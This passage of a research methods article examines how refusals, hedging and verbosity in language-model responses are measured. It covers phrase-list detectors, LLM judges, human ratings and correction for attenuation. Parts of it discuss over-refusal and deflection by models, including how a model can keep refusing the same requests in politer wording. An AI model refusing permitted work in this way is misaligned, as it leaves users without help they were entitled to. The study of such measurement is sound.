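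2. They looked for recurring openings among the refusals that the basic list had missed.
3. They kept an opening only if at least 98% of the responses that began with it were refusals.

This added only two openings for Qwen2.5-7B and four for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then compared the detector's decisions with refusal labels decided by a majority vote of three classifiers. The prompts came from JailbreakBench, the larger WildJailbreak collection, and XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous. The following numbers of missed refusals are calculated from the published percentages.

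| Prompts | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 5 of 104 (4.8%) | 0 of 103 |
| XSTest | 29 of 187 (15.5%) | 4 of 212 (1.9%) |
| WildJailbreak | 191 of 816 (23.4%) | 24 of 795 (3.0%) |

On XSTest, the detector matched the classifiers' labels on 93.6% of Qwen2.5's responses and 99.1% of Llama's. Both rates are much higher than the 77.5% in the protein study, although the XSTest labels came from classifiers rather than people. A researcher who tested the list only on Llama might have concluded that phrase matching was almost perfect.

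The detector's performance on Qwen2.5 depended heavily on the prompts. On JailbreakBench, 87 of the model's 91 refusals of harmful requests began "I'm sorry, but I", which any refusal list would catch. Its refusals on WildJailbreak must have been more varied, since the detector missed nearly a quarter of them, even though the researchers had also taken their training prompts from WildJailbreak, which should have helped.

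Only 4.3% of the missed refusals across the seven models started to comply and then declined, a pattern that a detector will miss if it checks only openings. Most of the missed refusals opened by deflecting the request, pushing back against it or declining in words that were not on the list. Whether some of these responses are refusals may depend on the definition. If a user asks for a joke about a nationality and the model replies "Jokes like that can hurt people", the classifiers might count the reply as a refusal while a human annotator sees an answer that criticises the request.

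As with hedge words, a longer list of phrases would find more refusals but also mislabel more answers as refusals. For example, "It's important to" can begin either a refusal or a helpful answer about smoke alarms, so the 98% rule excludes it.

### When the error differs between models

The table above suggests that real phrase lists miss a larger share of some models' refusals than of others', so comparisons between models suffer from the differential error described earlier. If a list missed the same share of every model's refusals and false alarms were rare, it would underestimate all the rates but still rank the models correctly.

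Suppose two models each refuse 50 of 100 requests. Model A usually writes "I cannot", and a phrase list matches 45 of its refusals. Model B declines indirectly, with replies such as "Let's talk about something safer", and the list matches 20. If the list matches no other replies, the measured refusal rates are 45% and 20%, a 25-point gap due entirely to phrasing.

The error could also reverse a real difference. If model B refused 80 requests and the list still matched 40% of its refusals, the measured refusal rate would be 32%. Model B would appear less likely to refuse than model A, although it refuses far more often.

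Researchers need to know the list's recall for each model separately, because testing it on a mixed sample from both models wouldn't solve the problem. In the first version of the example, the list finds 65 of the 100 refusals, a recall of 65%. Dividing both reported rates by 0.65 gives 69% for model A and 31% for model B, which widens the false gap from 25 points to 38. The protein study's validation results combine 32 models, so they don't show which models' refusals the phrase list missed.

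In the figures from Howard and colleagues, Qwen2.5 refused 1,107 of the 2,650 prompts and Llama refused 1,110, or about 42% each, according to the three classifiers. The phrase detector missed 225 of Qwen2.5's refusals and wrongly flagged 18 other responses, which gives a refusal rate of 34%. For Llama, it missed 28 and wrongly flagged two, which gives 41%. The detector would therefore show a gap of seven percentage points between two models that refused about equally often.

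The wording of refusals can also change within one model. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal activity as the models generated responses. The researchers had 11 ways to make a model refuse more often, each based on a different set of prompts. All 11 had similar effects on the refusal rate but produced different styles of refusal. Some responses cited a policy, some asked for missing context and others gently changed the subject.

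These interventions were artificial, but ordinary retraining could plausibly have a similar effect. If an update replaces "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" with a polite change of subject, a phrase list will count fewer refusals. The developer might conclude that the model has become more helpful, even though it still refuses the same requests in a less blunt way.

### A classifier can mistake hedging for refusal

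Replacing the list with a language model that reads the whole response should catch more indirect refusals, as it did in the protein study. But the language model makes errors too, and they can also differ between models.

In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) asked 26 models survey questions about values, covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The models were supposed to choose a point on the survey's scale. To detect refusals, the researchers first searched for common refusal phrases and then had a small language model, Gemma-3-4B, judge the full response.

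Three annotators checked 500 random responses that the judge had labelled as refusals. By majority vote, 136 of them (27.2%) contained a real answer. The annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.976, so the result doesn't depend on one strict reader. Zahraei and colleagues describe three common patterns:

- The model explained that it had no survey data and then gave an estimate anyway.
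- The researchers had asked the model to answer as a resident of a particular country, but it answered as an AI assistant.
- The model declined to give a personal opinion and then offered a value as a hypothetical example.

The first pattern is close to the hedging described in earlier sections. A judge that labels it as refusal has a problem with discriminant validity, because its refusal score rises when a model only expresses doubt. The third pattern is harder to classify. The response contains a number the researchers could use, so it isn't a refusal if refusing means leaving the question unanswered. But the model also states that it won't answer, and a codebook could reasonably count that statement as a refusal. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that such responses lie on a spectrum between refusing and answering, which a yes-or-no label can't record.

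The check covered only responses that the judge had flagged, so it measures the judge's precision, 72.8%, but not its recall. To estimate how many refusals the judge missed, people would have to read a sample of the responses it labelled as answers.

The researchers had also written a rule-based program to find mislabelled refusals. It flagged 138 of the 500 responses, and the annotators confirmed 123 of those. The annotators disputed none of the 345 responses that the program classified as clear refusals. So a fixed rule can be useful even for checking a language model, if someone has tested the rule on the same kind of text.

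The program then flagged 36.5% of all 218,901 responses that the judge had labelled as refusals, compared with 27.6% in the sample of 500. A simple random sample would very rarely differ this much by chance, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The sample may therefore understate how often the judge was wrong across the whole study.

The mistakes were concentrated in a few models. Zahraei and colleagues measured how much more often each model refused sensitive questions, such as those about gender equality, than harmless ones. They then relabelled the responses that the program had flagged and recalculated the difference.

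| | Extra refusals on sensitive questions, original labels | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 26 models | 7.3 points | 6.2 points |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 27.3 points | 11.6 points |
| FANAR-1.9B | 20.5 points | 1.9 points |

Relabelling hardly changed the average, so the study's general finding that models refuse sensitive questions more often still holds, but its result for FANAR-1.9B does not. That model's extra refusals were nearly three times the average with the original labels and less than a third of the average after relabelling. Both FANAR-1.9B and Aya-Expanse-8B tend to write long, hedged responses that go off topic, and the judge often mislabelled these as refusals. The corrected figures still contain some error, since the annotators rejected about one in nine of the program's flags.

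In these studies, the phrase lists mainly undercounted refusals by models that decline indirectly, and Gemma-3-4B overcounted refusals by models that hedge at length. Switching from one method to the other could therefore change which models look most cautious. People would have to label responses from each model to determine which ranking is right.

### Separating kinds of refusal

Researchers sometimes also need to know why a model declined. A study of overcaution, for example, should exclude cases where the model declines to draw a picture because it can't produce images. A phrase list is little help in separating these cases, because a model could say "I can't help with that" both when it is being cautious and when it lacks the ability.

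von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, developed 16 categories of refusal under two headings. "Should not" refusals concern matters such as privacy, the law and explicit content. "Cannot" refusals arise when the model lacks a skill, can't handle images or other formats, lacks information or receives a request that makes no sense.

The researchers concluded that some refusals would fit more than one category in any intuitive set. For example, a text-only model asked for a graphic image could decline because of the content, because it can't make images, or for both reasons. They also considered a category for ethical objections but left it out because it overlapped too much with the others.

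The researchers let annotators assign several categories to one refusal, which makes agreement harder to measure. Suppose one annotator chooses privacy and another chooses both privacy and the law. If agreement requires identical sets, their agreement is zero. If the researchers instead divide the number of shared categories by the number that either annotator used, it is one half. Agreement figures from studies that use different rules are therefore not directly comparable.

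Even when each refusal gets only one label, finer categories make agreement harder to reach. Two annotators who both choose "privacy" also agree that the refusal belongs under "should not", but two who agree on "should not" may still choose different categories within it. Splitting a category can therefore lower the percentage of matching labels or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. (Kappa can move in either direction, because agreement by chance also becomes less likely.)

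The way annotators work can hide these disagreements. Von Recum and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest categories for more than 8,600 refusals, and one person checked each suggestion. This saves time, but a person undecided between two categories may accept the one GPT-4o suggested. The researchers also had four people label 500 refusals without seeing GPT-4o's suggestions or one another's labels, which better tests whether people can tell the categories apart.

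The researchers selected the 500 refusals to cover the categories evenly, so the sample was not typical of what users see. They had also built the larger collection by searching for responses similar to known refusals. Such a search can miss refusals with unusual wording, much as a phrase list does, so agreement could be lower on responses taken at random from a new model.

The two broad headings are enough for many purposes. Researchers can still record the finer categories and merge them later if annotators can't apply them consistently. Splitting broad labels into finer ones requires people to read the responses again.

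## Whether counts and human ratings rank models alike

The refusal tests checked detectors one response at a time. But to find out which of two models over-explains more, you only need their averages to be in the right order. A measure that is often wrong about single responses can still rank the models correctly over a large sample, because its random errors average out. Systematic errors remain, so a large sample can also make a wrong ranking look certain.

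### What averaging can and can't fix

Suppose a program scores over-explanation from 1 to 5. Model A's true average is 3.0 and model B's is 3.4. Scores for individual responses vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1.5, partly because prompts differ and partly from the program's mistakes. The table shows how often the program would correctly score model B higher if this variation follows a bell curve. In the last column, the program also scores every response from model B 0.6 points too low, perhaps because it misses model B's kind of padding.

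| Responses per model | Correct order, random variation only | Correct order, model B also scored 0.6 too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 46% |
| 25 | 83% | 32% |
| 100 | 97% | 17% |
| 400 | Almost 100% | 3% |

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found a similar gap between single verdicts and rankings. The study compared five LLM judges' verdicts on answers from nine systems with human votes. On single verdicts, the median kappa was only 0.217. Rankings were compared using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The median tau was 0.667, so the median judge ordered 30 of the 36 pairs of systems as people did. The two best judges matched people on 34 pairs and the worst on only 21.

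A fairly good ranking doesn't show that a judge's errors are random. The researchers simulated judges that disagreed with people as often as the real ones did, but at random. Every real judge's tau fell within the simulated range. With only nine systems, that range is so wide that a biased judge could fall within it too.

A bias that affects all the ranked models about equally does little harm to the ranking. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that every model it tested as a judge of spoken answers preferred the longer of two answers that people had considered equally good. The judges' ranking of systems still had a correlation above 0.9 with the human ranking, because the bias mainly affected close calls and favoured no particular system. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found a bias that did favour one group. LLM judges placed every search ranker based on a language model above a group of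 reference rankers, the reverse of the human ordering.

Even a measure that treats every model alike can rank them wrongly. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that consistent behaviour from a judge is enough to recover the ranking when there are two score levels, but not when there are three or more. With two levels, such as hedged and unhedged, the reported rate is

*f* + (*s* − *f*) × *p*

where *p* is a model's true rate of hedged responses, *s* is the share of them that the detector finds, and *f* is the share of unhedged responses that it wrongly flags. If *s* and *f* are the same for every model and *s* is larger, a model that hedges more always gets a higher reported rate.

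Suppose hedging is rated 0 for none, 1 for mild and 2 for strong, and a program finds all the strong hedging but misses all the mild. Model A hedges mildly in every response, so its true average is 1. Model B hedges strongly in 40% of its responses and does not hedge in the rest, so its true average is 0.8. The program gives model A an average of 0 and model B an average of 0.8, which reverses their order even though it applies the same rule to both. A hedge lexicon that misses mild expressions could reverse the order of two models in the same way.

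### Six counts across 25 models

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared six surface counts with human ratings. The study's main aim was to test whether models' self-descriptions match their behaviour. They mostly didn't, with an average correlation of 0.09 between self-descriptions and human ratings. The counts provided a second measure of behaviour, independent of the raters.

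Contreras wrote 20 casual prompts, such as "when did the roman empire fall?" and a request for a Mother's Day card. Each of the 25 models answered every prompt five times, giving 2,500 responses. Through the recruitment site Prolific, 151 people rated six responses each, giving 906 ratings of 300 responses. They marked how much they agreed with five statements on a five-point scale. The statement for verbosity was "The AI provided more information than what was asked for", which is close to over-explanation as defined earlier. The statement for guardedness was "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked".

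Three LLM judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the full set of responses on the same statements, except that no judge rated models from its own developer. The counts also covered all 2,500 responses. Three came from short phrase lists:

- Disclaimers, such as "keep in mind", "as an AI" and "this is not medical advice"
- Offers of further help, such as "let me know", "feel free to" and "would you like"
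- Refusals, such as "I can't", "I must decline", "consult a doctor" and "emergency services"

The others were word count, formatting density (headings, lists, bold text and code blocks) and the rate of exclamation marks. Contreras averaged each measure by model and calculated the correlations across the 25 models. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Responsiveness means addressing the user's specific situation instead of answering generically.

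| Count | Rating it should match | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with LLM judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Verbosity | 0.44 (0.08 to 0.73) | 0.87 (0.79 to 0.96) |
| Disclaimers | Verbosity | 0.41 (0.01 to 0.63) | 0.48 (0.11 to 0.73) |
| Offers of help | Verbosity | 0.18 (−0.23 to 0.54) | 0.17 (−0.30 to 0.51) |
| Formatting per 100 words | Responsiveness | 0.11 (−0.27 to 0.54) | 0.00 (−0.42 to 0.41) |
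| Exclamation marks per 100 words | Responsiveness | 0.06 (−0.26 to 0.36) | 0.05 (−0.20 to 0.27) |
| Refusal phrases | Guardedness | −0.42 (−0.65 to −0.12) | 0.05 (−0.30 to 0.50) |

With a correlation of 0.44, word counts and human ratings would often differ on which of two models is more verbose. If both measures followed bell curves, they would put about 65% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The ends of the correlation's confidence interval correspond to 53% and 76%.

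Contreras concludes that the judges' verbosity ratings can be explained almost entirely by length, while people give length only moderate weight. However, the judges rated every response that went into the word counts, while people rated only 12% of them, between 7 and 19 per model. If the sample for one model happened to contain mostly short answers, people would rate that model as less verbose than expected from its overall word count. This would lower the correlation between human ratings and word counts even if people judged verbosity only by length.

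The judge figures also need checking. The paper reports a correlation of 0.53 between human and judge ratings of verbosity, but the scores it lists for each model give about −0.2. The listed human scores correlate at 0.35 with the models' own descriptions of their verbosity, close to the 0.40 the paper reports, so the error may be in the listed judge scores. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, and the 0.87 should be recalculated from the original ratings before anyone relies on it.

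### Refusal phrases that went with less guardedness

Models that used more phrases from the refusal list seemed less guarded to human raters. Contreras suggests that the prompts called for varying degrees of caution rather than outright refusal, and that the phrases on the list matched polite deflections. This would explain why few of the matches were real refusals. It doesn't fully explain the negative correlation, since a model that deflects a question is also being guarded.

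Another possible explanation is that the program counts refusal phrases that can also appear in full answers. In response to one prompt, a model could fully explain how magic mushrooms might help with depression and what the risks are, then add "consult a doctor", which counts as a refusal phrase. A Mother's Day card could match if it contains "I can't thank you enough". The program also counts matches per response without dividing by length, so long and thorough answers have more chances to match.

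The refusal count may therefore have mostly measured how much advice a model gave. Contreras sensibly doesn't interpret the results for this list, but without the human ratings, a reader could easily have assumed that the models with the highest counts were the most cautious.

### How noisy ratings limit a correlation

Human ratings contain random error, so even a perfect measure of verbosity would not correlate perfectly with them. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) defines the ceiling on this correlation as the correlation a perfect predictor would have with the human ratings.

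Contreras tested how reliable the models' average ratings were by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into two random halves and comparing the halves' averages across the 25 models. After a Spearman–Brown correction for the smaller number of ratings in each half, the reliability was 0.62 for guardedness but only 0.31 for verbosity.

The raters agreed somewhat better on the verbosity of single responses, with an intraclass correlation of 0.42, though the two statistics aren't strictly comparable. Averaging doesn't necessarily raise reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that is real, because it reduces real variation as well as error. Single responses range from one sentence to a long lecture, while the averages of 25 models lie much closer together, so even a small error can change the models' order.

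Random errors in two measures are unrelated, so they don't make the measures rise and fall together. They do make each measure more spread out, which lowers the correlation. If *ρ* is the correlation without random error, and *a* and *b* are the reliabilities of the two measures, the observed correlation *r* is on average about

*r* = *ρ* × √(*a* × *b*)

Researchers call this weakening attenuation. To correct for it, they rearrange the formula:

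*ρ* = *r* / √(*a* × *b*)

We can treat word count as exact and set its reliability to 1. The ceiling for verbosity is then √0.31, or about 0.56. The corrected correlation between word count and human ratings is

*ρ* = 0.44 / √(1 × 0.31) = 0.79

If the human ratings were perfectly reliable, they and word counts might order about 79% of pairs of models the same way, instead of 65%. The corrected figure is close to the judges' 0.87, so the study gives little reason to think that people care much less about length than LLM judges do.

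The same correction changes the correlation for refusal from −0.42 to −0.53. Random error in the ratings weakens a correlation but doesn't tend to reverse its sign, so it is a poor explanation for the negative correlation.

### How far to trust the correction

The correction makes the estimate larger but not more precise. Dividing the ends of the confidence interval by 0.56 gives a range from 0.14 to 1.31. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the data are compatible with anything from a weak relationship to a perfect one. The 25 models also come from only 17 developers, and models from the same developer may resemble one another, so the sample may provide less independent evidence than 25 unrelated models would.

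That range also leaves out the uncertainty in the reliability of 0.31, which is an estimate from the same small sample. The corrected correlation would be 0.98 if the true reliability were 0.20, and 0.62 if it were 0.50. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that reliabilities that are too low inflate the corrected correlations, and it cuts off any beyond 1.

The reliability of 0.31 could equally be too high. People gave about three ratings per response, and Contreras split the ratings at random, so both halves probably include ratings of some of the same responses. An unusually long answer in a model's sample could then raise that model's average in both halves, and the method would count this accident of sampling as a real difference between models. The correction would then be too small.

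A corrected correlation also describes ratings that nobody has collected. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* makes this point about a program that scores second-language speech. The 2026 paper corrects the program's correlation with human fluency ratings to 0.83 but warns against treating that figure as a human standard, since a single trained rater reached only about 0.62. Similarly, the corrected 0.79 doesn't mean that ranking Contreras's models by word count would match the existing human ranking any better than the uncorrected 0.44 implies.

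### Is it length that people notice?

The word-count result may look weak because the ratings are noisy, in which case word count could still be a usable proxy for verbosity. Or the raters may be responding to something else that often, but not always, goes with length.

The corrected correlation favours the first reading. But even if 0.79 were exactly right, length would account for only about 62% of the real variation between models in perceived verbosity (0.79² = 0.62).

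The raters' instructions favour the second, because raters were asked about unrequested information, not length. The annotation guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human judgments of model responses, state that two equally long responses can differ in verbosity if their prompts call for different amounts of detail. Disclaimers correlated with human verbosity ratings almost as strongly as word count did. People may notice disclaimers, or the correlation may be an effect of length, since longer responses have more room for them.

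Contreras also favours the second reading, because models' descriptions of their own verbosity tracked human ratings (0.40) better than word count (0.12). He suggests that these descriptions match how much unrequested material people perceive. But the confidence intervals run from −0.18 to 0.70 and from −0.23 to 0.47, so the difference may be due to chance.

Contreras has released the responses and ratings, so researchers could start by counting the words in only the 300 responses that people rated. If the correlation across models then rises well above 0.44, it was low partly because the two sets of responses differed. The same data would show how well word count predicts verbosity ratings of single responses.

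More ratings would also help. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a study of how safe streets look to people, the ceiling rises from 0.366 with one rating per image to 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty. By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising the reliability of the verbosity ratings from 0.31 to 0.70 would take about five times as many ratings, or roughly 190 for a typical model. The added ratings should cover more responses, with every model rated on the same prompts. If the true correlation is 0.79, the observed correlation should rise to about 0.66 at that higher reliability. If the observed correlation stays at 0.44, the corrected figure will fall to 0.53, and word count will look like a much weaker proxy.

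Neither step would show whether people respond to length or to unrequested material, because the two tend to occur together. Researchers could separate them by editing responses so that only one changes. One version could state the same facts in twice as many words, and another could keep the original length but replace some of the requested information with unrequested facts. If people rate the first version as more verbose, length itself matters to them, although the statement about "more information" might need rewording to test this fairly. If they rate only the second version as more verbose, word count is useful only where length and unrequested material occur together.

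### When a high correlation may not be enough

Researchers also use automatic measures to judge consistency, the degree to which a model's answers to the same prompt have the same meaning. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested such measures against the perceptions of 2,976 people.

Wu and colleagues used 50 questions about short stories and 50 real prompts from chatbot users. One of three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-9B or Mistral-7B) answered each prompt 10 times. The 10 answers to a prompt form 45 pairs, so the study had 4,500 pairs, of which 2,938 were unique. Each participant rated five pairs on a six-point scale for how similar the two answers were in meaning, for a total of 14,880 ratings. They dropped the highest and lowest ratings for each pair and averaged the rest.

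They compared these averages with four automatic measures of similarity. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, while BERTScore and the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) compare embeddings. The rank correlations with human ratings were between 0.71 and 0.75 over all pairs, and USE had the highest.

When the researchers averaged the similarity scores to measure the consistency of each response and each prompt, the best correlations rose to only about 0.8. A combination of 16 scores based on the probabilities a model assigns to its words did about as well as USE, without needing repeated answers. Wu and colleagues still concluded that the automatic measures differ meaningfully from human judgment and recommended using human ratings more widely.

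Whether a correlation of 0.75 is poor depends partly on how high a correlation the random error in the ratings allows. The average for a pair often uses only about three ratings after the extremes are removed, so random error must lower the correlation somewhat. A prompt's score combines ratings of up to 45 pairs, which should remove much of that error, but the best correlation for prompts is still only about 0.8. The measures therefore probably miss something that people notice.

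The overall figures also hide large differences. On the story questions, USE correlated at 0.91 with human ratings of Llama's answers but only 0.53 for Mistral's. On the real prompts, the correlations for all four measures and all three models were between 0.51 and 0.70. The story questions usually have short answers, and a program can more easily recognise that two short answers match than compare two open-ended ones.

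The study can't show whether the automatic measures would rank the three models as people do, because each prompt went to only one model. USE might be less accurate at detecting when Mistral's answers mean the same thing, and so could overstate or understate how consistent Mistral is compared with Llama. Or Mistral's answers to the story questions might have varied less in similarity, which would lower the correlation without biasing the comparison. To find out, researchers would have to give all three models the same prompts and compare the human and automatic averages for each.

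## Language models as annotators

An LLM judge seems to combine the scale of a word count with an annotator's grasp of context. It can label a large collection overnight, and researchers can give it the codebook they wrote for people. But its labels have their own random error and bias, and readers can't inspect the rule behind them as they can with a word list.

### From codebook to labels

Suppose researchers want to label hedging in 50,000 responses, using the codebook entry from earlier. They would typically work in five steps:

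1. They turn the codebook into a prompt with the definition, codes, examples and rules for hard cases, followed by the user's question and the response. They leave out the name of the model that wrote it.
2. They specify an output format, often JSON, in which each piece of information has a named field that a program can read. One field might hold the code and another the words that justify it.
3. They run the prompt several times on each response, because a model may label the same text differently on different runs.
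4. They combine the runs, usually by majority vote for categories and by averaging for scores.
5. They compare the results with human labels on a sample of responses.

If the judge has to quote the words that justify its label, a program can confirm that they occur in the response. But the quote doesn't show that the judge chose the label because of those words. A judge that labels every medical answer as hedged could still find a "may" to quote in most of them.

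### When the prompt or model decides the result

Language models may label texts differently when given two versions of a codebook with the same meaning, whereas people should label them in much the same way. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) compares studies in which models labelled moral themes in online comments. When researchers asked GPT-4 about each theme separately, it found only about 15% of the comments that people had labelled as about authority. When they listed all the themes at once, it overused the label so much that at most 19% of the comments it assigned to authority belonged there. Labels for another theme, care, stayed fairly stable.

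Researchers call it "LLM hacking" when the choice of model or prompt leads to a false conclusion, whether or not anyone intended it. To find out how often this happens, one team had 18 models do 37 labelling tasks from social science, with five to seven prompts for each task. The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with every set of model labels.

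The table shows how often the conclusions differed. The middle column covers GPT-4o, which had the lowest overall error rate. The last column gives the share of hypotheses for which at least one combination of model and prompt produced the error.

| Error | Rate for GPT-4o | Possible with some combination |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a difference that the human labels don't show | 26.3% | 94.4% |
| Missing a difference that the human labels show | 31.7% | 98.1% |
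| Finding a significant difference in the opposite direction | 4.3% | 68.3% |

Where the human labels showed a difference, GPT-4o's labels led to the wrong conclusion 36% of the time. The average of this and the 26.3% rate of false differences is about 31%. The smallest models were wrong about half the time, close to the 53% for random labels.

Accurate labels didn't guarantee correct conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 score of 96% still led to the wrong conclusion 16% of the time. A few mistakes are enough to create a difference between two groups if most of them fall in the same group.

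Only part of the 31% is model error, because a second team of human coders would also fail to reproduce some borderline results. Repeating the calculation with such a team would show how much of the 31% comes from the models. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The last column mainly shows what can happen when researchers try many combinations and report only one. With 18 models and five prompts, researchers can test a hypothesis in 90 ways. If each test had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 99%. Real combinations aren't independent, but the calculation shows why researchers should report every combination they tried.

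Researchers can also commit to a procedure before seeing its results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes preregistering the analysis for a model not yet released, so that nobody can choose a prompt because it gives the desired result. The paper reports a preregistered test of seven configurations that had produced a hacked result on an earlier model. On the first eligible model released afterwards, the hacked result failed to carry over in six of the seven.

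The success rate is based on only seven cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to almost 100%. The method also addresses only selective reporting and does not correct bias. If the old and new models both mistake politeness for hedging, the error will carry over even if the researchers register their plans carefully.

### Five runs that agree

Running a judge several times measures only its random error. Averaging the runs reduces that error but leaves bias unchanged. A judge that treats every mention of a risk as strong concern will do so in every run.

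In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) used a Qwen3.5 model to score texts that companies, public bodies and citizens had submitted to a European Commission consultation on AI. The model rated each text from 0 to 5 for its concern about safety, its concern about rights and its support for explainable AI. For 348 submissions, they also had the respondent's answers to survey questions on these subjects.

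The model's scores hardly changed over five runs, with intraclass correlations between 0.994 and 0.996. But they had little connection with the survey answers.

| Subject of the model's score | Correlation with the matching survey answer | Correlations with the other two survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.03 | −0.02 and 0.01 |
| Rights | 0.18 | 0.13 and 0.16 |
| Explainability | 0.10 | 0.07 and 0.07 |

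The second column tests convergent validity and the third tests discriminant validity. The scores did badly on both. The rights score, for example, correlated with support for explainability almost as strongly as with concern about rights. The scores may reflect how much a text discusses AI's problems in general.

Random error can't explain such low correlations. Even if the survey answers had a reliability of only 0.5, correcting for attenuation would raise the highest correlation from 0.18 to just 0.25.

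A better explanation is that the prompt and the survey measured different things. The question in the prompt was "Does the text talk about safety risks?", whereas survey respondents were asked how concerned they were about them. A trade association may write ten pages about safety because regulators expect it to, without being especially worried. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't treat the survey as the truth. The text scores might be a good measure of what organisations emphasise in public, but they are a poor substitute for the survey answers.

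The mismatch also differed between groups. After putting both measures on a common scale, the researchers subtracted each respondent's survey score from their text score. The average difference was +1.00 for business associations and −0.70 for public authorities. Using the text scores to measure private concern would therefore make business associations look much more worried, relative to public authorities, than their survey answers suggest.

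A hedging study could go wrong in the same way. A judge prompted to label whether a response mentions uncertainty could reliably flag "Historians don't know who built the tower", even though the model may be stating this with complete confidence. Running the same prompt ten more times wouldn't reveal the problem, but running ten differently worded prompts might, because the labels would probably change between "mentions uncertainty" and "expresses doubt about its own claim".

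### Right labels on the wrong grounds

A judge can match the human labels without measuring the construct if it relies on some feature of the text that usually accompanies the construct. Pita calls this a shortcut. In one experiment he cites, researchers trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the models learned to answer yes when the two sentences shared most of their words. This worked well on ordinary examples, but accuracy fell below 10% on examples designed to make the rule fail, where guessing would have given 50%.

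Those models were much simpler than current ones, but shortcuts can also distort real research. Pita describes a study in which four language models labelled 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 codes developed by sociologists. For 10 of the codes, the models' errors were related to who the interviewee was. For instance, the errors on parents' ambitions for their children's education differed between refugees and hosts, and between parents of sons and parents of daughters. An analysis of the models' labels could have found differences that weren't in the interviews.

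A smaller model trained on the sociologists' labels had biased errors on only one code, so the difficulty of assigning the labels probably doesn't fully explain the language models' errors. The study didn't establish which features of the text led to those errors.

A judge model that labels hedging might similarly learn that medical answers usually contain hedges and label all of them as hedged. Its labels would match human labels well as long as most medical answers did contain hedges. If a new model gave medical advice without hedging, the judge would miss the change the researchers most wanted to detect.

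Pita proposes a method called grain calibration to show what a label depends on. Researchers split the construct into yes-or-no questions, have the judge quote the words that support each answer, and combine the answers with an explicit rule. For hedging, the questions might be:

- Does the sentence contain wording that expresses doubt?
- Does the doubt concern one of the response's own claims?
- Does the wording do more than soften a request or correction?

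The researchers then fit the rule to human labels, for example with a regression that gives each answer a weight. If the answer to the first question receives nearly all the weight, the final label depends mostly on whether doubtful wording is present, which a word count could measure with less computation. The researchers would then rewrite the questions and try again.

This makes errors easier to trace, but Pita only proposes the method and leaves a full demonstration to a later paper. The weights show how much each answer affects the label but not how the judge reached that answer. A judge could take a shortcut on the second question too. The weights also depend on the human labels, so if the annotators ignored whose claim was in doubt, the regression would also give it little or no weight.

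### A judge that falls back on length

A language model annotating over-explanation can take the obvious shortcut of scoring long responses as verbose. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) shows how this can happen even when the instructions mention necessity. In one experiment, a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored the verbosity of chatbot responses from 0 to 4. After each round, it wrote an account of how it had made its decisions, and Claude Opus 4.6 used that account to revise the scoring rubric. The aim was to match human scores from the HelpSteer2 dataset.

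In one run, the first revised rubric defined verbosity as the amount of text a response uses "relative to what was needed". But the judge also had to estimate the response's length first and score it by that length. A one-line answer should get 0 or 1, several paragraphs or a long list should get 3, and "walls of text" should get 4. A 20-step repair guide with no wasted words would therefore get at least 3.

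According to its next account, the judge gave a 3 or 4 to almost anything longer than three sentences and rarely considered whether the extra detail was useful. The account listed several responses that the judge had scored 4 and people had scored 2. A habit like this could also explain the 0.87 correlation that Contreras reported between LLM judges' verbosity ratings and word count, if that figure is right.

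The judge's account isn't strong evidence of how it worked, though it is plausible because it closely matches the rubric's instructions. Its accounts gave 2 as the correct score for a response in one round and 1 for the same response in the next. Elsewhere in the paper, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its code for one task would use at least one of a list of built-in functions, but only one of its five attempts did. Zeng and colleagues recommend treating such self-reports as suggestions to test. In this case, researchers could lengthen responses with necessary detail and see whether the scores rise.

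Later revisions created a different problem by making the rubric measure repetition instead of length. By the fourth round, a response could score a 3 or 4 only if it repeated itself, and new information did not count as verbosity, however much there was. The earlier response with ten different facts about Jupiter would therefore score no higher than 2.

The human scores may have encouraged this. Most of the examples had a score of 1 or 2, so Opus told the judge to choose 2 when unsure. This instruction is good for reducing error but poor for detecting verbosity. Suppose people score 100 responses: 75 as 2, 15 as 1 and 10 as 3. A judge that always answers 2 would be right 75% of the time and never wrong by more than one point, but its kappa would be 0 and it would give every model the same average.

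### Scores on a continuous scale

Hedging and verbosity come in degrees, so researchers often want a score with more levels than a codebook can define. The simplest approach is to ask the judge for a number from 0 to 100. But the scores may bunch around a few values, such as 70, 80 and 85, so different responses can get the same score.

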